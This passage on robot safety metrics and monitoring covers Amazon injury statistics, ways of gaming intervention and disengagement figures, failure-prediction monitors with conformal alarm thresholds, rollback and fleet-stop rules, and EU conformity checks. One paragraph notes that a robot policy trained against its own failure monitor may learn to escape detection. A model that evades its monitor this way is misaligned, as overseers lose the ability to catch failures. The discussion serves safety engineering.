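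Reveal found a worse result in weekly records from more than 150 warehouses between 2016 and 2019. Among centres that ship small and medium-sized items, the rate of "serious" injuries was more than 50% higher at sites with robots than at those without. OnLabor's *Amazon's approach to robotics is seriously injuring warehouse workers* quotes similar figures from a union coalition for 2019, when robotic sites had 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers, over 54% more than other sites.

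Much of the disagreement comes from definitions. Reveal counted an injury as serious if it led to days off or restricted duties, so its figure includes many injuries that Burtch and colleagues call non-severe. If a conventional site has 30 severe and 70 non-severe injuries a year, the 40% fall in severe injuries and 77% rise in non-severe ones would give 18 severe and 124 non-severe injuries, or 42% more in total. If it started with 70 severe and 30 non-severe injuries, the total would fall by 5%. A company that reported only injuries with lost workdays would report a 40% fall in both cases.

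Whether an injury counts as severe also depends on management. A strained back is a severe injury if the worker is sent home, but not if the worker gets a desk job for two weeks. If robotic sites have more light work to offer, that could explain part of the 40% drop. I know of no evidence that they do, but a target for lost workdays gives managers a reason to find such work.

### What the comparisons show about cause

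Reveal and the union coalition compared robotic sites with other sites. Robotic sites could have more injuries because they are busier or have more new staff, even if the robots have no effect. Reveal's documents give some evidence of such a difference. Before Prime Day in 2019, Amazon was bringing between 1,200 and 2,000 seasonal workers into each robotic site in one region, and its safety staff called this a high-risk situation.

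Burtch and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by measuring how much strains and sprains increased relative to cuts, fractures and bruises from ordinary to busy periods, then comparing robotic sites with conventional ones. This comparison would show no difference if robotic sites were simply more dangerous all year, or if the holiday rush raised every kind of injury equally. It showed a larger relative increase in strains and sprains at robotic sites, as we would expect if robots make people repeat the same movement faster. However, an influx of untrained seasonal workers at robotic sites could produce the same pattern if beginners are especially prone to strains.

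The study is therefore good evidence that pace is part of the explanation, but it doesn't show how much of the 77% the robots caused. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026) reports that the study drew partly on records of more than 150 warehouses from 2016 to 2019. This matches Reveal's records, so the two analyses probably aren't independent. The figures are also too old to describe Amazon's current robots.

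All these counts include only recorded injuries. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous* (2026) cites estimates that official databases miss up to 70% of occupational injuries. Targets can make underreporting worse. A former safety worker told Reveal that managers offered pizza parties for a streak of injury-free shifts, so some people worked through pain so that their colleagues wouldn't lose the pizza. Amazon's executives argued that the company's rates looked high because it had begun recording every injury in 2016. If so, part of the increase after 2016 came from better records.

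### The Senate report and Amazon's reply

*The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the US Senate HELP Committee, examines Amazon's pace of work, with or without robots. The staff interviewed 135 people and obtained 285 documents from the company. Their main findings are that Amazon disciplines workers for being slow, that this pressure makes safety procedures hard to follow, and that the company rejected changes that would have reduced injuries.

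The most informative evidence comes from Project Soteria, an internal Amazon study. In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, Amazon paused discipline for slow work and gave workers unlimited unpaid time off. Total injury rates fell by 40% compared with 2019. The Soteria team analysed more than 4 million data points on about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks to find which of 42 variables explained the fall. The team concluded that both policies had helped. At some sites, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first warning about speed. Each additional 15 hours of flexible time off lowered the likelihood of a reported injury by 15%.

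The team asked to keep both policies, and Amazon's leadership refused. It wanted proposals that would reduce injuries without harming productivity or delivery times.

Soteria had far more data than any outside study, but the pandemic changed many things at once, and a statistical model can separate their effects only if it includes the right variables. Injuries could also lead to warnings. A worker whose back already hurts may slow down, receive a warning and report the injury a week later. An experiment that paused warnings at randomly chosen sites would show whether warnings cause injuries.

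Amazon replied that the study was flawed, that the company never used it, and that its own economists had found the errors. According to the committee, those economists attributed injuries partly to workers' "frailty". Amazon also cites a Washington State case in which a judge, after six weeks of testimony, dismissed the state's citations and found that the regulator had not established that the pace of work was hazardous. Amazon says the ruling was upheld on appeal. The ruling counts against the committee's conclusion, though it doesn't prove that the pace is safe.

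Amazon's main argument is that deliveries became faster between 2019 and 2023 while its recordable injury rate fell by 28% and its lost-time injury rate fell by 75%. But it also says it sped up delivery by storing goods closer to customers and removing steps, not by pushing people harder. If that is right, delivery speed is a poor measure of how fast people work, and the trend can't show whether faster work injures them.

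The size of the improvement also depends on the starting year. The committee calculates 9.01 recordable injuries per 100 workers in 2019 and 6.54 in 2023, a fall of 27%. It also reports that the 2019 rate was 24% above the 2017 rate, which puts the 2017 rate at about 7.3. The fall from 2017 to 2023 is therefore only about 10%.

Amazon and the committee also compare the company's injury rate with different averages. In 2023 the average was 4.8 injuries per 100 workers for all warehouses and 5.4 for those with at least 1,000 employees. Amazon prefers the second figure because its buildings in that comparison average 1,400 employees. The committee objects that only 40% of Amazon's warehouses are that large, and that Amazon employs nearly 80% of the people who work in such buildings, so the average largely reflects Amazon's own injury rate. The objection seems strong to me, though Amazon's rate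 was above both averages.

More recently, Amazon reports that its worldwide recordable injury rate fell by 43% over the six years to 2025 and its lost-time rate by 70%. It doesn't separate robotic sites from conventional ones, so these figures don't settle whether robots made a difference. A plant that installs the factory robot can avoid this problem by recording injuries at the stations before and after it on the line, for at least a year before installation.

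### Improving the figure without improving the robot

A robot's maker can raise a reported figure in several ways that leave the robot unchanged.

A robot maker can lower its reported intervention rate by choosing easy sites. Suppose a factory robot needs help once per 1,000 loose, dry parts and ten times per 1,000 oily, tangled ones. A maker whose pilots handle equal numbers of both would report 5.5 interventions per 1,000 parts. If it moves the pilots to sites where 90% of the parts are loose and dry, it can report 1.9.

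A count of interventions in the home can leave out remote help. When a kitchen robot can't tell a glass from its reflection, a worker in an office may look through its camera and mark where to grasp. Even if this happens ten times a meal, the robot appears to the family to clear the table alone, and "no interventions in the home" would be literally true. The family would want to know about the help because a stranger can see into their home. An investor would want to know because the maker has to pay for this work on every robot it sells. A fairer measure is the minutes of human attention per meal, including remote help.

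A company can also change what counts as an intervention, for instance by counting only those that last more than 30 seconds, or by treating five pushes on the same jammed part as one event. It can discourage people from stopping the machine by paying a bonus for uninterrupted shifts or requiring a form after every stop.

### California's disengagement reports

A figure of this kind has been disputed in the testing of self-driving cars. California requires companies that test these cars on public roads to report the miles they drive and the number of *disengagements*. VentureBeat's *California DMV releases latest batch of autonomous vehicle disengagement reports* quotes the official definition, which covers cases where the car leaves autonomous mode because it has detected a failure of the technology and cases where safe operation requires the test driver to take immediate manual control.

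The word "requires" leaves room for judgement. If a driver brakes because a cyclist wobbles, the company could decide afterwards that the car would have coped and leave the event out. Critics similarly complained that the definition lets companies withhold some events. On a plain reading, the definition also excludes remote help, such as a person in an office telling the car which lane to use, as long as the car stays in autonomous mode.

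The 2019 figures from The Verge Today's *California DMV self driving car disengagement report data* show how little anyone can conclude from the rate. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Company | Miles in 2019 | Disengagements per 1,000 miles | Number of disengagements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 1.45 million | 0.076 | about 110 |
| Cruise | 831,040 | 0.082 | about 68 |
| Aurora | 13,429 | 10.6 | about 142 |

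Waymo's rate was 7% lower than Cruise's, but with so few events, a gap that small could easily be due to chance. Aurora's rate was about 140 times Waymo's. Its software may have been worse, or it may have tested on harder roads or told its drivers to take over sooner, and the rate alone is not enough to tell which.

All three companies criticised the metric. The criticism is more credible coming from Waymo and Cruise, which had good scores and so had less reason to dismiss the metric. Fenwick's *Autonomous vehicle reporting data is driving AV innovation right off the road* argues that the metric encourages companies to test in easier conditions and to prefer road tests over more informative virtual ones. These sources show that companies had the incentive and opportunity to improve the figure artificially, but not that any company did so.

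On the other side, Consumer Watchdog's *Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel* used the reports as evidence that the cars still needed human drivers. Claims Journal (2020) called the reports selective and self-reported, but also the only standardised measure available. California still publishes them, and the California DMV's *Autonomous vehicle permit holders in California* (2026) covers more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025.

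Disengagement reports may be more useful as descriptions than as scores. The US Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) set out to use them to sort failures by cause. A company can help by describing each disengagement honestly, even though its disengagement rate is of little use for comparing it with other companies. But if the public ranks companies by that rate, they have a reason to record fewer events, which also leaves investigators with fewer descriptions.

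### Waiting longer before stepping in

Suppose the factory robot has trouble with a part four times an hour, for example because the part has caught on the edge of the bin. At first, workers free the part immediately. Then the plant manager gets a target of halving interventions per hour and tells the workers to wait 30 seconds in case the robot succeeds without help. It does half the time. But it sometimes bends the part or the gripper while pulling.

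| Per 100 hours | Workers step in at once | Workers wait 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Times the robot struggles | 400 | 400 |
| Interventions | 400 | 200 |
| Struggles that cause damage | 4 (1%) | 20 (5%) |
| Staff cost at $5 per intervention | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Cost of damage at $400 each | $1,600 | $8,000 |
| Total cost | $3,600 | $9,000 |

Interventions have fallen from four an hour to two, so the manager has met the target. But the robot's ability has not changed, damage has risen fivefold, and the plant pays two and a half times as much.

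Waiting can make sense. It saves $1,000 in staff costs and causes 16 more cases of damage, so it saves money overall if each case costs less than $62.50. A plant that handles cheap plastic clips might sensibly tell its workers to wait. But presenting the lower figure as an improvement in the robot would be misleading, because the robot struggles 400 times either way.

The change can also affect later training. A maker that trains its robot on deployment runs, as Amin and colleagues did, uses the corrections experts make when they step in. After the change, it has half as many corrections to train on, and some of the runs now labelled as successes show the robot wrenching a part free.

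In a home, the delay could be more serious. A parent told that the kitchen robot "learns best when left alone" may hesitate while it lifts a pan near a child. Nobody should have a target or a reward for leaving a robot alone when they think someone could get hurt.

### Countermeasures

The cases above show what goes wrong with a single target, but they don't test the remedies, and each remedy has its own drawbacks.

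*Paired metrics* combine a figure that people want to raise with one that gets worse if they cheat. Reporting interventions together with damage would have exposed the manager's change within a few weeks. But people can shift the harm to something neither figure measures, such as injuries to their own backs. Serious harm is also often too rare at a single site to serve as the second figure.

A limit on harm can also be treated as an allowance. After rejecting Soteria's first proposals, Amazon's leadership had the team look for the highest picking rate that would keep the likelihood of injury below a threshold. The team arrived at 341 items an hour instead of 282, provided that Amazon also made several other changes, including a more than sixfold increase in unpaid time off. The committee found no sign that Amazon adopted the plan. A plant reasons the same way when it chooses the fastest robot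 among those that scrap at most 5 parts in 10,000. That is fine for scrap, but applied to injuries it treats the present number of injured people as acceptable. The plant should instead lower the injury limit every year and not give up the improvement for higher output.

*Fixed definitions* stop a maker from changing what counts when the figures look bad. The contract for the factory robot could define an intervention as any human action, on site or remote, that changes what the robot does next. But a fixed definition can become outdated. For example, one that counts only the times a driver takes the wheel will miss help given remotely from an office. When a definition has to change, both the old and new versions should be used for a few months, so that nobody mistakes the effect of the new definition for a trend in performance.

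*Unannounced samples* check the log against what happened. A reviewer picks 20 hours of video at random and counts every intervention. If the log shows two an hour and the true rate is four, the reviewer should find about 80 where the log lists 40, a gap much too large to be chance. Samples of this size are little use for rare injuries. They also add to the surveillance of workers, who may stop the robot less often if they expect a reprimand for it, so the plant should agree not to use the recordings for discipline. Unannounced filming is unacceptable in a home. The maker can ask some families to agree to a week of recording, but they may behave differently when they know they are being filmed.

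*Separating measurement from pay* means that people whose bonuses depend on a figure don't produce it. For the factory robot, quality inspectors could count the scrap and someone outside the production department could count the interventions. But outsiders know the work less well and often depend on logs kept by the people they are checking. Separate teams also aren't necessarily independent. Amazon had a second team review Soteria's findings, but both teams worked for the same leadership, which decided what to do with the results. A plant could have the inspectors report to its safety committee, which would include worker representatives, though the committee would need technical help to understand the reports.

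## Monitoring robots in service and responding to faults

Even a plant that defines damage and interventions honestly may not learn of a fault until scrap piles up. Some faults need a response within a second, and others show up only in months of records. The maker and the operator therefore have to decide in advance what the robot records, which readings can stop it, who reviews the rest, and who may switch off one robot or all of them.

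### What to record and when to review it

Whatever records the law requires, the log for each run should contain the time, the instruction, the robot's movements, every alarm, and every human action, on site or remote. It should also contain the policy version, the monitor version and the alarm threshold, so that people can later tell whether a rise in breakages began with an update. The outcome should be recorded from a source other than the monitor, such as the drill's sensor or the family's report.

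During a run, software checks readings that may need a response within seconds, such as the distance between a knife and the nearest person. Someone reviews alarms, stops, breakages and near misses every day. Once a month, someone looks for slow trends, such as longer cleaning times, and watches a random sample of runs that raised no alarm, because reviewing only the alarms can't reveal faults that the monitor missed. If a reviewer watches 200 such runs in a factory and finds no fault, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1.5% on the share of runs without alarms that had a fault.

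Stopping a failing robot early also cuts the recording short, which leaves less data on the failure for training monitors. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) trained monitors on a physical robot whose operator stopped failing attempts early, so each recording had only about two seconds after the failure began. On two tasks, one type of monitor had an AUROC of 0.70 and 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. In simulation, with equally few runs, it reached 0.86 to 1.00. To get better data without putting people at risk, the maker can let the robot carry on failing with plastic cups in an empty test kitchen.

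### Monitors that work during a run

*SAFE* (2025), the failure predictor mentioned earlier, computes a failure score from the long lists of numbers that a policy's network produces before each movement. These lists look similar when a policy is failing, even across different tasks. Training requires only a label for whether each whole run succeeded or failed, and each score takes less than a millisecond to compute. On simulated tasks left out of training, the better of its two versions had an average AUROC of 0.78, against 0.74 for the best alternative. In examples from a physical arm, the alarm came in time to call someone but too late to prevent the failure, because the arm had already frozen or the object had already slipped out of the gripper.

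*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) introduces Sentinel, a monitor that looks for two kinds of failure. To detect one of them, it uses the fact that a policy typically plans a short sequence of actions, carries out part of it and plans again, so successive plans overlap. Sentinel measures how much the plans differ where they overlap and adds up the differences over the run. The total rises quickly if a robot keeps switching between passing a glass on the left and on the right.

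A robot can act consistently while doing the wrong thing, such as putting plates in the oven, so Sentinel also uses a vision-language model to check from video whether the robot is making progress. In simulated tests with mostly this kind of failure, adding the video check raised the share of failures caught from 44% to 93%, while the false-alarm rate rose by 7%. On a physical robot pushing a chair, Sentinel caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs. With so few runs, the true detection rate could be as low as 72% and the false-alarm rate as high as 40%.

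Speed is a practical problem for both checks. In 2024, the vision-language model took 14 seconds on average to answer, which is far too slow to prevent an injury when a robot is moving a knife near someone's hand. The consistency check requires sampling many plans at each step, and *SAFE* found that sampling even ten made two large policies 1.5 and 2.2 times slower.

Another common approach is to raise an alarm when the scene looks unfamiliar. Agia and colleagues tested three such detectors on a simulated task of closing boxes of unfamiliar sizes, and all three raised an alarm on every successful run.

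A high AUROC may also mean very little. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) found that a score based only on elapsed time perfectly separated simulated failures from successes, because every failure ran until the time limit. A more useful measure for a buyer is how many failures the monitor catches before they happen.

In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether monitors catch failures in time, using an AI model to mark when each failure began. They trained a monitor, VLA-TuG, on the moments before a failure. On a physical robot doing familiar tasks, it caught 48% of failures in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. On unfamiliar tasks it caught 26%, and a version of SAFE caught 25%. An alarm that went off at random at the start of runs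 would score 20%, so neither monitor gave much warning on unfamiliar tasks.

### Setting the alarm threshold

A failure score needs a threshold above which it triggers an alarm. *Conformal prediction* sets the threshold from past runs and limits how often successful runs cause false alarms. For a limit of 5%, the kitchen robot's maker could do the following:

1. Keep the policy and the monitor fixed, and record 99 successful meals under the conditions in which the robot will work.
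2. Note the highest failure score during each meal.
3. Sort the 99 scores and use the 95th smallest as the threshold.
4. In service, raise an alarm as soon as the score exceeds the threshold.

If the next meal is also a success under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any rank among the 100 scores. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, which has a probability of 5%. This limit applies to the whole meal, however often the monitor checks.

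At a 5% false-alarm rate, a family that eats three meals a day would get about one false alarm a week. The factory robot, working 16 hours a day at 90 parts an hour, would produce 72 a day if each part counts as a run. The plant needs a much lower limit on false alarms, which requires more calibration runs. A 5% limit requires at least 19 successful runs, and a 0.1% limit requires at least 999. Agia and colleagues had only ten for their physical robot. Even if the threshold is set at the highest of those ten scores, a new successful run can exceed it one time in 11.

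The 5% is also an average over all the sets of 99 meals the maker might have recorded. For any one set, the true rate will usually be between 2% and 10%. Podolinsky and colleagues found that, even on familiar tasks, a standard conformal threshold kept false alarms within the target in only 8 to 10 of 14 simulated experiments, depending on the target.

The guarantee does not limit missed failures. A monitor that produced random scores would satisfy it and miss about 95% of failures. Limiting misses requires examples of failures, so Podolinsky and colleagues use both successful and failed runs to look for a threshold that meets a false-alarm limit and an early-detection limit with 90% confidence. Their method found no such threshold in 4 to 7 of the 14 experiments. In the rest, both limits held every time on familiar tasks. Finding no threshold is still useful, because the maker learns before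 deployment that the monitor isn't good enough.

### When the guarantee stops holding

The argument about ranks holds only if the calibration runs and later runs come from the same pool, a condition called *exchangeability*. If the maker calibrated the monitor on family dinners, a party with 20 guests may produce high scores even when the robot works correctly. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) states that its guarantee covers only successful runs like those used for calibration.

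Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set a SAFE-style monitor to a 5% false-alarm rate, but the rate averaged 26.5% on tasks the monitor hadn't seen. In Podolinsky and colleagues' experiments, the standard threshold met its target on unfamiliar tasks at most 3 times in 14. Their method did better but was still unreliable, meeting its false-alarm limit in 40% to 86% of the experiments where it found a threshold. *SAFECAST* (2026) finds that training and calibrating a monitor on deliberately altered scenes can make it more robust.

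Updating the policy can cause the same problem, because it changes the network whose internal patterns the monitor relies on. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) replayed 434 recorded runs of four policies on physical arms. A fixed monitor had an AUROC of 0.62 on its original task, but only 0.54, little better than chance, after a switch to another task. Each switch changed both the task and the policy's weights, so the study doesn't show how much each contributed to the drop. Adjusting the threshold can't fix this, because the monitor's scores now barely separate failures from successes.

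Training a policy against its own monitor is even riskier. If the maker subtracts the failure score from the kitchen robot's reward, the robot may become more careful, or its network may change so that the monitor no longer detects a slipping glass. In the second case, missed failures could increase while false alarms stay rare. Wan and colleagues point out that selecting runs by the monitor's scores also breaks exchangeability, and that a single correction stops working after the next round of training. The maker should therefore keep the monitor used in service out of training and recalibrate it on fresh runs for every new version.

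A monitor can also keep learning. Jadhav and colleagues refit the last layer of theirs after each run, using only whether the run succeeded, which raised the AUROC after a switch from 0.54 to 0.66. Their alarm threshold changes only after successful runs. With a target false-alarm rate of 10%, a false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and a success without an alarm lowers it by 0.005, so nine of these successes cancel out one false alarm. After *N* successes, the average false-alarm rate is within 21/*N* of the target, or about two percentage points after 1,000. The factory robot would complete 1,000 runs in about 11 hours, while a single family's robot would take 11 months.

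This method requires knowing how each run would have ended, which can't be observed when an alarm stops the robot. The study avoided the problem by using recorded runs, which the alarms couldn't interrupt. A plant could let the robot continue after a randomly chosen tenth of its minor alarms, as long as nobody is inside the fence. A home robot shouldn't do this when an alarm concerns people.

### How many alarms staff will see

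Take the 10,000 movements a day that Rachman and colleagues use in their example, and suppose ten of them are real faults. A monitor that detects 90% of faults catches nine. If it also raises a false alarm on 1% of the other 9,990 movements, staff see about 100 false alarms, for a total of 109. Podolinsky and colleagues give the general formula for the share of alarms that are real:

share = *π* × *d* / (*π* × *d* + (1 − *π*) × *f*),

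where *π* is the share of movements that are faults, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. Here it gives 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.00999), or about 8%. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, 109 alarms take nine hours. Staff will probably start dismissing them without looking.

The plant can raise the threshold or add a second check. The detection and false-alarm rates below are invented.

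| Arrangement | Faults caught | Faults missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 9 | 1 | 100 | 8% |
| Higher threshold: detects 70%, false alarms 0.1% | 7 | 3 | 10 | 41% |
| Second check that confirms 90% of real faults and rejects 90% of false alarms | 8.1 | 1.9 | 10 | 45% |
| Second check that confirms 90% of real faults but rejects only half of false alarms | 8.1 | 1.9 | 50 | 14% |
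| Alarm if either of two independent monitors reacts | 9.9 | 0.1 | 199 | 5% |

As with reward models, a second check helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first, so it shouldn't rely on the same camera. The plant will miss more faults if both checks must agree, so it shouldn't require agreement where a missed fault could injure someone. For example, an alarm about a hand near the gripper should stop the arm immediately, but an alarm about a crooked part can wait for a second sensor to confirm it.

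The problem gets worse as robots improve. If a better policy cuts real faults to one a day, the original monitor still raises about 101 alarms that day, and fewer than one in 100 is real.

### Whether an alarm is worth acting on

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested whether acting on alarms helps. They saved the state of a simulated robot throughout each run, then restored it many times to compare the outcomes of different responses. They also included a penalty for stopping and starting again, setting each reset equal to ten times the duration of a typical successful run.

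On these assumptions, even a monitor that recognised every failure at once would be worth using only if it raised false alarms on no more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs. One real monitor raised an alarm when the arm had barely moved for a while. It caught 88% of one policy's failures, but on average only at step 133 of 220, when stopping saved little. To be worth using, it needed a false-alarm rate below 1%. The team had set it for 5%, and the actual rate was 7.25%.

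The result depends heavily on what a failure costs. In the simulation, a failure wasted time but never broke anything. In the earlier factory example, a worker's intervention costs $5 and each case of damage costs $400. Checking 109 alarms would cost $545 a day, and catching nine faults in time would save up to $3,600, so the plant should check them even though 92% are false. Failures were also fairly rare in the main simulations, occurring in 11% to 14% of runs. With a weaker policy that failed 34% of the time, one monitor did reduce costs.

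A gentler response than a reset can make false alarms less disruptive. The team tried a fixed routine in which the arm freezes, lowers and releases any held object, backs away and then continues. In 14 of one policy's 66 failed runs, there was a point from which the robot would probably have succeeded by continuing. With the routine, there was such a point in 33 of them. Using the routine instead of a reset cut the added penalty from alarms by a factor of 3 to 13, though no monitor clearly beat ignoring alarms in the main tests. The routine made recovery less likely for weakened versions of the same policy, so a maker has to test each response with the policy it will ship.

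### Updates and drift

An update can make a robot worse at something the maker didn't test. It is safer to release the update in stages, to homes chosen at random, and compare those homes over the same days with homes that keep the old version. Comparing this month with last month could confuse the effect of the update with the effect of something else that changed, such as the start of the school holidays.

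Suppose the old version of a kitchen robot needs help at 5 meals in 100 and breaks something at 1 in 1,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in either rate, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the maker needs about 54 events across the old and new versions. For requests for help, this takes about 360 meals with each version, or little more than a day if each version is in 100 homes and makes three meals a day in each. For breakages, it takes 18,000 meals with each version, which is 60 days with 100 homes per version or six days with 1,000. The maker could therefore try the new version in 100 homes for three days, then in 1,000 for a week, and then update the rest.

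The maker needs to set the rule for rolling back an update before releasing it, because a team that has spent six months on an update can easily persuade itself that a dozen extra breakages were bad luck. If the new version breaks things as often as the old one, each should have about 21 breakages after a week in 1,000 homes. The maker could commit to restoring the old version if the new one has at least 11 more breakages. This rule would reject an equally good update about one time in 20 and catch a doubling of the breakage rate about nine times in ten. To decide earlier, the team needs a statistical test that permits repeated checks. Injuries are too rare for a comparison like this, so the maker should pause the release after any injury the robot may have caused until someone has investigated.

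To prepare for a rollback, the maker should store each policy with its monitor and threshold, because a threshold set for one version may be meaningless for another. A plant with only one robot can run the old and new versions on alternate days instead of comparing groups of robots.

If alarms fall by half after an update, either the robot has improved or the monitor has stopped detecting its failures. The factory can tell which by checking its scrap, but the kitchen robot's maker has to rely on reports from families and on runs that people have reviewed.

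Performance can also drift without an update, for example when gripper pads wear down or a camera gets knocked. If the factory robot handles 1,440 parts a day and scraps 5 in 10,000, it scraps an average of 0.7 parts a day. It would scrap four or more in one day by chance only about twice a year. If worn pads raised the scrap rate fivefold, that would happen about every second day, so four scrapped parts in a day is a reasonable trigger for an inspection.

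### Who may stop one robot or all of them

Anyone near a robot, including guests, temporary workers and the toddler, should be able to stop it without giving a reason. Restarting it should require more authority. In the factory, the shift leader restarts the robot after checking the cause, and in the home, one of the parents does.

A stop has to leave the robot in a safe position, which may take more than cutting the power. In the *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Mint, Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore says that a humanoid that loses power can fall over and crush someone. The founder of Neura Robotics says that when its 176-pound humanoid detects a problem, it tries to recover its balance and, if that fails, collapses onto itself. The kitchen robot is more stable, but it still has to put down any hot pan it is holding before it switches off.

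Only the maker can stop every robot that runs a faulty version. An engineer on duty should be able to order this alone, at any hour, and nobody responsible for sales should be able to delay it. If 10,000 kitchen robots each clear three meals a day, waiting 12 hours for a morning meeting would let faulty robots clear about 15,000 more meals. An unnecessary stop would leave 10,000 families to clear their own tables for an evening. The order should go only to robots running the affected version and make them put down what they are holding and accept no new jobs. Restarting the fleet should require approval from both the head of safety and someone outside the team that built the update.

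Operators need to be able to stop a robot themselves. A plant shouldn't need the maker's permission to switch off its robot, and a home robot's stop button has to work when the internet connection is down.

### Cameras and remote operators in the home

In a factory, a safety officer can watch the robot from the fence, and a drill can count the parts. In a home, a grandfather may be alone with the robot when it bumps into him, and if he doesn't mention it, nobody else will know. Reporting should be as easy as saying "that hurt", and the maker can also ask the family once a month whether anything went wrong. The robot can record any sudden jump in the force on its arm as evidence, without saving pictures.

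Privacy depends heavily on where the monitor runs. The monitor from Jadhav and colleagues takes about two milliseconds per check on one core of a small onboard computer and stores no recordings, so video doesn't have to leave the house. Sentinel's progress check sent video to a model in the cloud. A home robot should use an onboard monitor by default, although even a list of scores and times would show when the family eats and when the house is empty.

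Remote operators make privacy harder to protect because they have to see the room to help. The buyer's consent when ordering the robot doesn't cover other people in the room, such as a grandfather or a dinner guest. The robot should ask permission before each remote session and show clearly, with a light or a sound, that someone is watching. If nobody answers, it should put down what it is holding and leave the rest of the table as it is. It should ask even after a danger alarm, since it can stop without anyone looking through its camera.

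Software could blur people in the video, but then the operator might not see a child's hand beside the glass. The onboard limits on distance and speed therefore have to stay in force during remote control.

Before buying, the family should find out in writing who can look through the cameras and from which country, what the company keeps and for how long, and whether it trains on the recordings. The family should also ask whether it can see a list of past sessions and delete the video, and what share of meals the robot can handle without remote help. If the robot can handle only half, a family that refuses remote viewing will lose much of what it paid for.

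Deleting video quickly protects the family's privacy but can destroy evidence. The robot could keep the minute of video around each alarm on its own storage for 30 days, then delete it unless someone has reported a problem. After an injury, it should keep the recording until the investigation ends. The family should decide who outside the house may watch that recording, unless the law requires disclosure.

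### Triggers, people and deadlines

The thresholds and deadlines below are examples, and shorter legal deadlines take priority over them.

| Trigger | Kitchen robot | Factory robot |
|---|---|---|
| Someone orders a stop | Robot starts lowering its load within half a second; a parent restarts it | Arm stops at once; the shift leader restarts it |
| Safety limit broken | Knife within 50 cm of a person: robot stops itself; maker's duty engineer reviews the log within 24 hours | Fence opens while the arm moves: arm stops itself; safety officer checks it before restart |
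| Possible injury | Family switches the robot off and reports; duty engineer decides within an hour whether to stop the fleet | Shift leader stops the robot and saves the log; safety officer investigates the same day and informs the maker |
| Unusual damage | Two breakages in a month: maker's support team inspects within three working days | Four scrapped parts in a day: process engineer inspects before the next shift |
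| Update meets the rollback rule | Maker's head of safety orders the old version restored within four hours | Plant engineer restores the old version before the next shift |
| Weekly alarms double or halve | Maker's monitoring team reviews a sample of runs within a week | Process engineer compares alarms with scrap within two days |
| Remote viewing without approval | Maker's privacy officer cuts off access within an hour and tells the family within 24 hours | Plant's IT manager ends the session at once and informs the safety officer |

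If robots keep to their budget of one breakage per 1,000 meals, fewer than one home in 200 will have two breakages in a month's 90 meals by chance. Across 10,000 homes, that still means about 40 inspections a month, so the maker needs enough staff to do them. Each person in the table needs a deputy, because faults also happen at weekends. The maker should practise a fleet stop on its test robots before it needs one.

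## Checks before a robot is sold

Manufacturers and plants can choose most of their own thresholds for stopping or inspecting a robot, but the law also requires a check before sale. In the European Union, the manufacturer usually carries out this check itself. It covers safety, not how well the robot clears tables or loads parts. Only a few kinds of machine need examination by an independent organisation, and there is disagreement about whether these include robots that stopped learning before sale.

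### From risk assessment to CE mark

The main EU law for factory robots is the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. Some summaries, including the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023), give the original date of 14 January, which the EU corrected after publishing the Regulation. Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, notes that the Regulation never uses the word "robot". Its definition of machinery, roughly a set of linked parts with a drive system and a specific application, still covers most robots.

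*Conformity assessment* is the procedure that shows a product meets the legal requirements. The manufacturer starts with a risk assessment, which involves defining the machine's intended use and foreseeable misuse, listing the hazards, estimating how likely and how severe each injury would be, and deciding which risks to reduce. For the factory robot, the hazards would include a hand caught between the gripper and the drill, and a worker leaning over the fence to free a jammed part.

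The Machinery Regulation also sets the order in which a manufacturer must deal with hazards. It must first remove the hazard through the design if it can, for example by using a lighter arm. Then it must add protection, such as a gate that stops the arm when someone opens it. It may rely on warnings only for the risk that remains after these steps.

Besides preventing injuries such as crushed fingers, manufacturers have to reduce fatigue and psychological stress. They must consider principles that include not letting the machine set the work rate and avoiding monitoring that needs long concentration. Both matter in a plant where people fill the bin at the robot's pace or watch for alarms all day. But the Regulation gives no number for either, and these duties fall on the manufacturer, not on the manager who later sets a target of 90 parts an hour.

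The next step is the technical file, which documents how the machine meets the requirements and which the manufacturer must keep for at least ten years. National authorities can demand the source code or programming logic in the file if they need it to check compliance. This power is less useful when the robot runs a trained policy. The Regulation defines source code as software in a programming language that humans can understand, which doesn't cover the numbers in a neural network. Even with all those numbers, an inspector would still need to test the robot to find out what it does.

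The manufacturer then follows one of four assessment routes. Under *internal production control*, it checks its own design and production. The other three involve a *notified body*, an independent organisation that an EU state has authorised to carry out conformity assessments. The notified body examines a representative design, the manufacturer's whole quality system, or an individual machine.

Finally, the manufacturer signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the robot. By signing, it takes legal responsibility for compliance. If a notified body took part, its identification number follows the mark. A buyer can therefore see whether anyone outside the company examined the robot, but not which parts they examined.

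In a factory, the legal manufacturer may be the company that combines the arm, gripper and fence into a working system, rather than the company whose name is on the arm. An arm without a gripper or a task is usually "partly completed machinery", which comes with a different declaration and no CE mark for machinery. Whoever builds the full system has to assess it, and a plant that builds one for its own use is the manufacturer.

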